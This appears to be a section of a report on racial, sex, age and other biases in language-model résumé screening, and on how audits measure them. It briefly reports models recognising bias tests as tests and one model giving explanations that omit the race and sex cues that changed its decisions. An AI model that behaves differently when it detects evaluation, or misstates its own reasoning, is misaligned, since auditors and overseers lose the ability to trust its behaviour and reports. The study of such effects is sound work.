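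Colorado came closest to giving employers legal credit for compliance paperwork. Under its 2024 AI law, employers would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if they ran a risk-management programme, completed impact assessments and met other duties. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. Mills still gives "reasonable care" as the standard, but the replacement appears to rely instead on notices, explanations and human review, starting in 2027.

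Supporters of giving employers credit for testing can argue that without it, a cautious lawyer will advise against an audit, since the results could only help people who sue. Credit for a good test, and for acting on a bad result, gives employers a reason to audit their tools.

The objection to giving employers credit for testing is that they will produce whatever document earns it. Houston Harbaugh advises clients to keep confidential tests for legal advice separate from those they run to comply with regulations. An employer that does this can learn of a gap from the confidential tests and show a court only the compliance tests. If a company relies on part of its testing, a judge can order it to disclose the rest, but the applicants' lawyers must first know that the other tests exist.

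California's rule encourages genuine testing more than Colorado's presumption would have, because the test results and the employer's response to them count as well as the existence of a report. Its effect will depend on whether applicants can examine the underlying data. An employer that withholds its tests as privileged legal advice cannot also use them as evidence, but California's evidence code forbids courts to draw any inference from a claim of privilege. Judges will have to reconcile this ban with the rule that a lack of testing is relevant, and none appears to have done so yet.

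## Experiments that change the name on a résumé given to a language model

A correspondence experiment can show whether a hiring tool responds to race or sex itself, which impact ratios from real applicants can't establish. The researcher submits matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. Economists developed the method to test employers, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to large language models. Most models released since 2024 show either no measurable preference by race or a small preference for names associated with Black people. These preferences rarely break the four-fifths rule, and they can change with the wording of the prompt and the kind of answer requested.

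### The human baseline

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They chose first names that Massachusetts birth certificates showed to be far more common among one race, and dropped those that people in a Chicago street survey did not associate with the expected race. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a distinctively Black name on one stronger and one weaker résumé. They assigned the names at random, so any overall difference in responses had to come from the names.

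Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, or about one callback for every 10 résumés compared with one for every 15. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by 30% for White names but by much less for Black names.

Kline, Rose and Walters (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022) ran the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used as a comparison for systemic rejection. It sent roughly 83,000 applications, all for entry-level jobs, to 108 large companies. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points.

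Discrimination varied widely between companies. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, and they expect that at most one or two of these were wrongly identified. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, but these differences cancelled out on average. The racial gaps varied little between the outside providers that ran the companies' hiring websites, so screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between companies.

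### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this design with a language model in place of the employer. They took 6,007 entry-level US job postings from a similar mix of companies and invented four pairs of applicants for each posting. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers had 24,024 pairs after dropping incomplete records.

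The researchers gave the model one applicant at a time, along with the employer's name, job title, location and posting date. They instructed it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero.

In most pairs, both applicants got the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It advanced only the applicant with the White name in 953 of them and only the applicant with the Black name in the other 443. The callback gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 points in favour of White names. To check whether luck could explain such an imbalance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching answers:

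χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that differed in each direction. If names made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, χ² is about 186.

These are the results for eight of the 14 models:

| Model | Released | Racial group favoured, in points | Sex favoured, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
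| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No significant gap | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap | No significant gap |
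| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. The other four showed no significant gap between Black and White names. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women.

Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations and suggest that alignment, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour, caused it. They did not test that explanation, and their study included only one model from the older generation. They also describe that model's gap as larger than the employers' gap, which they put at 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues give the employers' gap as 2.1 points in their main result, and by that figure the model and the employers were almost equally biased.

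A model can also have a small average gap and still make many arbitrary decisions. GPT-oss-120b had a racial gap of only 0.16 points, but it gave different answers for the two names in 2,803 pairs, about 12%. It advanced only about 13% of applicants, so more than two-fifths of those it advanced under one name would have been rejected under the other. Some of these differences may come from randomness that remains even at a temperature of zero. The model advanced 45% of applicants in the test for sex, and Gao and colleagues do not explain why that rate was so much higher.

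### Why a clear preference usually passes the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule allows a shortfall of up to a fifth of the favoured group's rate. If that rate is p and the callback gap is g, the impact ratio falls below 0.8 only when:

p < 5g

A gap of three points therefore breaks the four-fifths rule only if the model advances fewer than 15% of the favoured group. The table applies the test to employers and models. The rates for the models are estimates from the rounded averages that Gao and colleagues published:

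| Who or what made the decision | Favoured group's rate | Other group's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago employers, 2001–2002 | 9.65% (White) | 6.45% (Black) | 0.67 |
| 108 large companies, 2019–2021 | 25.1% (White) | 23.0% (Black) | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.1% (White) | 89.9% (Black) | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% (Black) | 40.5% (White) | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% (women) | 22.1% (men) | 0.79 |

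The employers tested in 2001 and Llama-3.1-8B had nearly the same gap in percentage points, but only the employers fail the four-fifths rule, because they called back so few people that the same gap produced a lower ratio. The 108 companies pass as a group, although the evidence that they discriminated is overwhelming. Of the 27 comparisons that Gao and colleagues made, only Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women fails the rule.

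A more selective employer would not necessarily expose the preference, because gaps in points tend to shrink as the cutoff rises. If Llama-3.1-8B kept its three-point gap while advancing only 10% of applicants with Black names, the ratio would be 0.70. But if the model's underlying scores followed a bell curve, its preference would amount to a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations. The ratio would then be about 0.85 for an employer that took the top 5% and about 0.81 for one that took the top 1%, and both would pass.

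The four-fifths rule is also the wrong legal threshold here, because it is a guide to adverse impact, whereas a decision that changes with the name looks like disparate treatment, for which no minimum ratio applies. Kline and colleagues argue that an employer influenced by an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, though an experiment alone might not win a lawsuit. It is less clear how courts would treat a model that discriminates without anyone intending it to. In the Workday case, Judge Lin rejected the claim of intentional discrimination before any evidence about the software's behaviour had come out.

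### Why earlier studies disagree

Studies from 2023 to 2025 differ on which groups language models favour. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them. Haozhe An and colleagues (2024) had models write emails announcing hiring decisions, using 820 versions of the prompt. The models favoured White over Hispanic applicants, and acceptance rates varied between versions. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it scored women higher and Black men lower. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found moderate differences by race and sex in how models assessed applicants for teaching jobs. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists that study among those that found favouritism towards women and minorities.

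One of the best-known early results comes from Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), who tested three embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how close a résumé is to a job description. According to Keita and colleagues, the models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls them "generative retrieval systems", but an embedding model does not generate an answer, so there is no written verdict that an instruction to be fair could change. Results for embedding models may therefore not carry over to a chatbot that answers yes or no. Both kinds matter to applicants, because an employer can use an embedding model to narrow down thousands of résumés before a chatbot reads any.

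Results also depend on what the model is asked to decide. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis that tested models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, but most recommended lower pay for the women. With all industries combined, the pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar.

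Keita and colleagues found a similar split in a November 2026 study of five older models. They gave 2,484 résumés male and female identities and asked the models for salary estimates. The average estimate was between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male versions in every combination of model and assigned role. GPT-4o-mini, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, estimated $899 more for men, but it advanced women more often in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. An audit of callbacks alone would therefore misrepresent how the model treats women if the employer also uses it to set pay.

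Names explain only part of the salary gap, because Keita and colleagues also described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". In a separate test on 300 résumés, they varied the wording independently of the name, title and pronouns. Where these three had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

Prompts can also change how many candidates a model advances, and therefore whether a given gap between groups passes an audit. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking models for reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. Suppose a model advances 50% of women and 42% of men, a ratio of 0.84. If asking for reasons lowered those rates to 30% and 22%, the gap would still be eight points, but the ratio would fall to 0.73.

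### What happens when the prompt describes the company

Most of these experiments use short, generic prompts, but an employer is likely to add its own material. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the effect of such additions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They first gave the models real information technology résumés with the names changed, along with a simple prompt that told them not to discriminate. Differences in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

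The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the text for Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four anti-discrimination instructions the researchers tried, and 15 points with some individual instructions. A 12-point gap breaks the four-fifths rule whenever the favoured group's interview rate is below 60%. All the gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

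The effect was hard to predict. The racial gap under Meta's description disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap persisted after Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity language from Meta's text, which they had suspected was the cause.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Its written explanations never mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter who checked them for signs of bias would have found none.

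Since instructions proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared average activations for prompts about Black and White people, and for prompts about women and men, to find the direction in which each pair differed. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to a neutral point along each direction:

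v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction associated with race or sex, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If prompts about Black people average 3 on the race direction and those about White people average 1, b is 2. A résumé at 2.8 moves down to 2 and one at 1.1 moves up to 2, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart. The rest of the activation does not change.

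This correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It lowered general ability slightly, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The correction also worked when the résumé indicated race through a historically Black college rather than the candidate's name. Before the correction, the models favoured candidates linked to colleges such as Morehouse, the opposite of what Derek Mobley alleges about Workday's software.

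The method requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An employer that uses GPT or Claude over the internet would need the developer to apply it. The study also left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screener would have.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording in a job advertisement led some open-weight models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. A vendor's audit that uses a standard prompt would miss both effects, because each employer writes its own advertisements.

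### Tests of the newest models

In September 2026 Vohra and Ravikiran published a test of five recent models: the open-weight Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and had the models rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions and rank four candidates at a time. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction. In hiring decisions, the models advanced 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, so the impact ratio would be above 0.99.

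One model could still have a preference that barely shows in that average. If one of the five favoured a group by one point and the others were neutral, the average gap would be only 0.2 points. Vohra and Ravikiran also used minimal prompts, so their result does not rule out effects from company descriptions.

Their study exposed two problems with testing candidates side by side. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models tied them every time. But the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of racial fairness in particular. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A model that can identify a test may behave differently in real use, so the researchers also disguised the comparison by varying the candidates' qualifications.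 The models then gave that answer only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no significant racial effect.

The other problem was the order in which the candidates were listed. The candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking, at least as much as the largest racial effect in the same test. If an auditor always listed the White applicant first, that advantage would look like racial bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) raises the same concern about tests that make a model choose between two résumés.

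In November 2026, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 real CVs for 11 jobs in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*. They added either a name or an explicit statement of sex, ethnicity or origin to each CV and found no statistically significant effect on scores or rankings. They also ran the unchanged CVs seven times. On average, a single run left out 29.6% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's typical five-person shortlist, or about one and a half people, and 18.3% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's, even though nothing about the candidates had changed.

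This instability makes bias harder to find. The study also tested JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for fixed options without writing text. JEV's scores barely changed between runs, so the researchers could detect that it scored CVs with Black names 0.24 points out of 100 higher than those with White names. The ordinary variation in GPT-6 Luna's scores would hide a preference that small. An auditor who runs a test only once can therefore mistake random variation for discrimination, or fail to detect discrimination that exists.

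Laya, another decision model, gave identical results every time but was barely better than chance at telling suitable CVs from unsuitable ones. The two GPT models and JEV did better. Given one suitable and one unsuitable CV, they would score the suitable one higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By that measure, the models' limited ability to identify suitable CVs is a bigger weakness than any effect of names that Ul Haq and colleagues detected.

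Larger pools can make a ranking more sensitive to small changes. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), another November study, gave every candidate in a pool the same name, ranked them, and then replaced that name with one associated with another race. The top candidate changed in 17% of trials with 10 candidates and 45.5% of trials with 50. Because everyone in the pool had the same name, these changes did not give either race an advantage, but they show that details irrelevant to the job can decide who comes first.

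### What changing a name can establish

A correspondence experiment isolates the effect of a name and needs relatively few applications. If a model favours one group by one percentage point and the name changes its answer in 5% of pairs, about 1,900 pairs are enough for the gap to reach statistical significance. An auditor comparing separate groups of applicants with selection rates near 50% would need about 19,000 people in each group for the same gap.

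These results apply only to the models and prompts tested. None of the studies tested a complete commercial screener with an employer's own settings. Gao and colleagues gave the models a job title but no description of the work, and asked about one applicant at a time. A recruiter choosing five people from 500 needs a ranking, and a small difference in scores can matter far more near the top of a ranking than in a yes-or-no decision. A vendor might also remove names before giving résumés to the model, which would eliminate the effect these experiments measure but leave other clues to race, such as colleges, memberships or writing style.

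Names are also an imperfect signal of race. They can suggest social class, age or nationality, and many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names. Some evidence suggests that human employers respond mainly to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the typical education of mothers who chose it, and Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callbacks between first names associated with the same race and sex. Language models may respond to names differently.

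*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names with explicit labels, dialect and records of past conversations. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which summarises that work, the choice of cue affected both the size and the direction of the measured bias over 14.8 million prompts. A model that treats Emily and Lakisha alike may still treat two applicants differently if something other than their names reveals their race.

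Vendors could address the first limitation, the lack of tests on real products, by running matched applications through their own software with each customer's instructions. They could repeat the test whenever the underlying model changed. The expense is modest. All the requests in the November study by Ul Haq and colleagues cost $23 for GPT-6 Luna and $291 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

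## Biases in language-model screening that name tests and impact ratios miss

A vendor could run a name test before every release and still not know how its screener treats older or disabled applicants, or whether it picks people who can do the job. An application contains much more than a name, and a screener can treat applicants badly for reasons unrelated to the groups an audit compares. Researchers have studied these problems mostly in general-purpose models with invented applicants. Their results can help auditors decide what to look for in a commercial screener, but they don't measure how often these problems occur there.

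### Age, disability and dialect

A screener can estimate an applicant's age from a graduation year. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open-weight models choose between two candidates for the same job. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year so that the person seemed to be at most 35 or at least 45. All ten models chose the older versions less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. A model that chose younger candidates 52.5% of the time and older ones 47.5% would have an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. New York's audits do not cover age.

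Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions, a stage called post-training. Bone and colleagues compared each model before and after this stage and found that post-training lowered the rate for older candidates by an average of 3.6 points across the ten models, with declines in eight of them. For one model family, Olmo, they could also test versions from partway through post-training. The age bias grew when the model learned from example answers, but so did its ability to choose candidates by their qualifications, so a developer could not skip that step without losing the improvement.

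Many US employers include an optional question about disability on the application form, and the answers can reach the screening model. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, found that models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over otherwise identical candidates who declined to answer. An employer can prevent this by withholding the answers from the model.

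Clues in the résumé itself are harder to remove. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Glazko and others in which GPT-4 ranked résumés lower when they listed disability-related awards, though instructing it to be fair reduced the effect. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes disability bias as underexamined and warns that deleting protected traits fails when a model can infer them from other details. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of field experiments that found human recruiters discriminated against disabled and older candidates at least as severely as they did by ethnicity.

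*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English, each paired with a standard English version that expressed the same thing. The models rated the vernacular versions worse on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap was larger when a model was shown both versions together, as it might be when ranking candidates. Retraining a model to give both versions equal scores helped for some traits, but less reliably in side-by-side comparisons.

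Few people write a résumé the way they tweet, so the risk is probably greater for interview transcripts and free-text answers.

Researchers have done less testing on career gaps. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which biased outcomes rose by 22.2% when résumés contained only a name and a job title. This suggests a risk for people with little to list, such as those returning to work after caring for a relative, but the experiment did not measure how a model treats the gap itself.

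The wording of the job advertisement can also affect the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports an experiment in which six small models rated how well jobs suited candidates. Women got lower scores when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". The effect was moderate, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the scores. For non-White candidates, phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" had a larger effect, between 0.65 and 0.76.

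These figures probably overstate the risk for an ordinary application, because the researchers stated each candidate's sex or race and found in a follow-up experiment that this label was the main cause. In the test for sex, the job titles changed along with the wording. The researchers propose checking an advertisement's vocabulary and testing it with matched profiles before publication. An employer could do this without real applicants' data.

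### Applications written by a language model

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their applications, and the employer's model may favor writing in its own style. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had various models rewrite only the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

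Xu and colleagues define self-preference as the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other one. After they controlled for writing quality, the larger models scored between 67 and 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's score of 82 means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%. In comparisons that human judges also rated, the models consistently picked their own summaries, even when the judges thought the original was better written.

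To test the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues had models choose four finalists from ten candidates. Five candidates had summaries written by humans, and five had summaries written by the model making the choice. Those with model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

The effect on a full application is probably smaller, because the models in the pairwise test received only the summaries, typically about 50 words long. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with cover letters in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them from 1 to 10. The most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average when the scoring models received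 only the letters, but the largest gain was 0.12 when they also received the CVs.

Even a small preference for one model's writing can change who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked the candidates for each job by CV alone, then added cover letters written by one model for the top 25 and another for the bottom 25. When the same model wrote all the letters, about two of the top 25 dropped out of the top half. Nearly two more dropped out in the worst combination, in which the top 25 used Llama-3.1-8B, a free model that runs on a laptop, and the bottom 25 used DeepSeek V3.2.

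An impact ratio cannot reveal a bias against applicants who use free models, because employers do not record which software wrote an application and users of free models are not a protected group. If those users are disproportionately from one racial group, the ratio may fall, but the audit will not identify the reason. Applicants' opinions can also affect their ranking. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that most models ranked résumés with a professional but sceptical attitude to AI below matched versions without it.

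An auditor can test for self-preference by having several models and a person each write up the same candidate. Xu and colleagues want third-party audits to include such a measure. They also tried two remedies. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text reduced its self-preference score from 82 to 61, and having it vote alongside two small models with little self-preference reduced the score to 30. Two weak models can outvote a strong one, though, so an employer that uses the second remedy should check that the combined vote still shortlists good candidates.

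### Whether models choose the better candidate

Researchers can seldom check whether a screener picks good candidates, because nobody knows for certain which real applicant was better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) got around this by constructing pairs in which one candidate was better by design. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they wrote a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. Then they removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added the same number of preferred ones.

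Nine models compared the résumés and could also decline to choose. These are the shares of pairs in which five of them picked the better candidate. Each range covers two sets of résumés, written by different models:

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |
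| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |

For most models, over 80% of the errors were refusals to choose. Only Llama 3.1 8B usually erred by picking the weaker candidate. A refusal does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but an employer that needs a ranking will force the model to decide. The models did nine points worse on average on real résumés from an online forum.

The test is also easier than real screening because one candidate has all the other's strengths and more, whereas real applicants have different strengths. This difference helps explain why GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol did only modestly better than chance on the labelled CVs that Ul Haq and colleagues used.

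Castleman and colleagues also checked whether the models made more mistakes about some groups than others. When one candidate was better qualified, error rates were similar for Black and White men and women, so the study offers little evidence of unequal validity by race or sex. When the two candidates were equally qualified and the model had to choose, White men tended to fare worst, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. The study did not test age or disability.

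A model can also recognise qualifications and still react to how an applicant presents them. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that models that were better at picking the stronger candidate did not necessarily make stable decisions when the same evidence was presented differently. Simple keyword matching changed its decision in only 4% to 5% of cases but was worse than the best models at picking the stronger candidate. An auditor should therefore report both accuracy and stability.

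### Different models that reject the same people

An applicant rejected by one employer might get a fresh chance at another that uses a different model. *Monocultural Biases* tests this with ten models from ten developers, whereas the employers in the pymetrics data shared a single vendor. Bone and colleagues count a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose that candidate less than half the time.

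If each model were equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, the expected share would be:

P(at least 9 of 10) = (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

The actual share of candidate versions excluded was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which an employer would want. But the eight versions of each candidate differed only in signs of race, sex and age, so any differences in exclusion rates between those groups must come from the signs. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones. Across all combinations of race, sex and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

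The 17.3% does not estimate how many people would be rejected everywhere, because all ten models compared the candidate with the same rival, whereas a real applicant faces different competitors at each employer. The models were also given short structured profiles and were small enough to run on a single processor. Larger commercial models might differ in how often their decisions agree.

An employer cannot detect this problem by auditing its own tool. Ten employers could each have an acceptable impact ratio for older applicants while all rejecting the same older people. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standardised audits that measure how closely firms' biases match. A regulator could send the same test applications through every major screener and count the candidates whom nearly all of them reject.

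### People who follow the recommendation

Employers often respond to concerns about screening software by saying that a person makes the decision. According to a survey cited in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they do not reject anyone without human review. Human review protects applicants only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software.

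*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people. The participants chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Some received recommendations from a simulated language model whose racial bias the researchers controlled.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral AI. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched its bias, whichever group it favoured. HRD reports that when the AI was severely biased, participants picked the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time.

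Suppose a tool recommends the white candidate in 90 of 100 evenly matched pairs, and reviewers accept nine in ten of its recommendations. They would choose the white candidate 82 times, 81 by agreeing with the tool and once by overruling it. Without the tool, they would choose the white candidate about 50 times, so their review corrects only a fifth of the bias, reducing the excess from 40 to 32.

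Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Lists from the recommendation software alone were less fair by gender than those of recruiters who searched by hand. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people themselves.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, who can add candidates the software missed. The recruiters also chose when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard the job was to fill, so searches with and without recommendations may not be comparable. Kaya and Bogers measured only gender and studied a matching model, not a chatbot that generates arguments for its choice. They cite earlier work by Dell'Acqua in which experienced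 recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when the software was good, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

These results weaken the case for laws that treat human involvement as a safeguard in itself. New York's exemption for tools that do not outweigh other criteria applies even if managers nearly always agree with the software. The EU's AI Act requires that reviewers have the authority to override a tool, but that authority is of little use if they see no reason to object. An auditor could test the effect of human review by comparing each group's selection rate at the recommendation stage with its rate after review. If the two are nearly identical month after month, the review probably changes little.

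### What a yearly audit would notice after a model swap

New York requires a hiring tool to have been audited within the past year, but a vendor can replace the underlying model at any time, and an employer can quickly rewrite the model's instructions. In tests by Gao and colleagues, switching from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have reversed the direction of the racial preference, but in most cases both gaps were too small for an impact ratio to show the change.

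A larger change could also escape notice. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each month, and the vendor replaces model A with model B at the start of April:

| Period | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March, model A | 1,500 of 3,000 | 1,500 of 3,000 | 1.00 |
| April–December, model B | 4,500 of 9,000 | 3,420 of 9,000 | 0.76 |
| Whole year | 6,000 of 12,000 | 4,920 of 12,000 | 0.82 |

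Until the next audit, the employer's website shows the ratio for model A. The next audit covers the whole year, and its ratio of 0.82 is above the threshold even though the ratio for model B, the one in use, is below it. By then, model B has advanced 1,080 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. If the swap had happened in January, the audit would have shown 0.76, but only after a year of decisions.

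Opposite biases can cancel out entirely. If model A advanced 50% of men and 40% of women for six months, and model B did the reverse for the next six, both groups' yearly rate would be 45%. Auditors could avoid this by calculating a separate ratio for each version of the model and its instructions, if the vendor keeps a dated record of changes.

Some changes would not appear in the required tables, however long they lasted. Model B might score candidates lower for early graduation dates or higher for prose it generated itself. It might also be much worse at identifying good candidates, by the same amount in every group.

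### Testing at each release

Repeating matched-application tests by hand whenever the model, prompt or settings change would be laborious. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) propose a way to automate them. They work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, except for one academic. Language models write neutral résumés, some suited to the job and some not, then create variants that each differ in one signal of sex, age, residence, language or disability. The system under test ranks the résumés, and the software calculates nine measures, such as how far candidates move in the ranking and whether they stay on the shortlist.

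In an example with 100 base candidates and five jobs, every variant stayed within tolerance on scores and shortlist membership. Measures of ranking stability and quality produced some borderline results, including one for the neutral baseline. A test that raises a warning when nothing about the candidates has changed is measuring at least some noise. The ranking also came from an embedding model, which is more consistent than a chatbot.

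To audit a chatbot, the auditor needs a baseline for how much its results vary between identical runs. Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a demographic label to CVs that GPT-6.1 Sol had ranked in its top five, and between 3.7% and 14.8% of them dropped out, depending on the group. These drops are not evidence of discrimination, because 18.3% of the top five changed even when the CVs stayed the same.

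Testing at each release needs no personal data. If the bias came from a signal in the test, testing would catch the swap in the example before any woman applied. It would miss bias from signals nobody thought to include. The test also has to use the employer's own instructions and advertisements, because these can change the result.

### Flagging single decisions

Matched tests with invented people do not help an applicant whom the tool has already rejected. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes checking each real decision by scoring the application twice:

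Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

Here s(x) is the applicant's actual score, and s(x′) is the score after the auditor changes the details that reveal the applicant's group to match the favoured group. The method flags the decision if the change moves the applicant across the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 70. If an older applicant scores 66 and would score 72 with a recent graduation year, Δ is −6 and the method flags the decision. If the score would rise from 40 to 46, Δ is the same but the method doesn't flag the decision, because the employer would have rejected the applicant either way.

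Barach tested the method on census data, using high income as a stand-in for selection. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the strongest signals found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% for a review guided by group membership alone. This would save a lot of work for an employer with only one recruiter available to recheck rejections.

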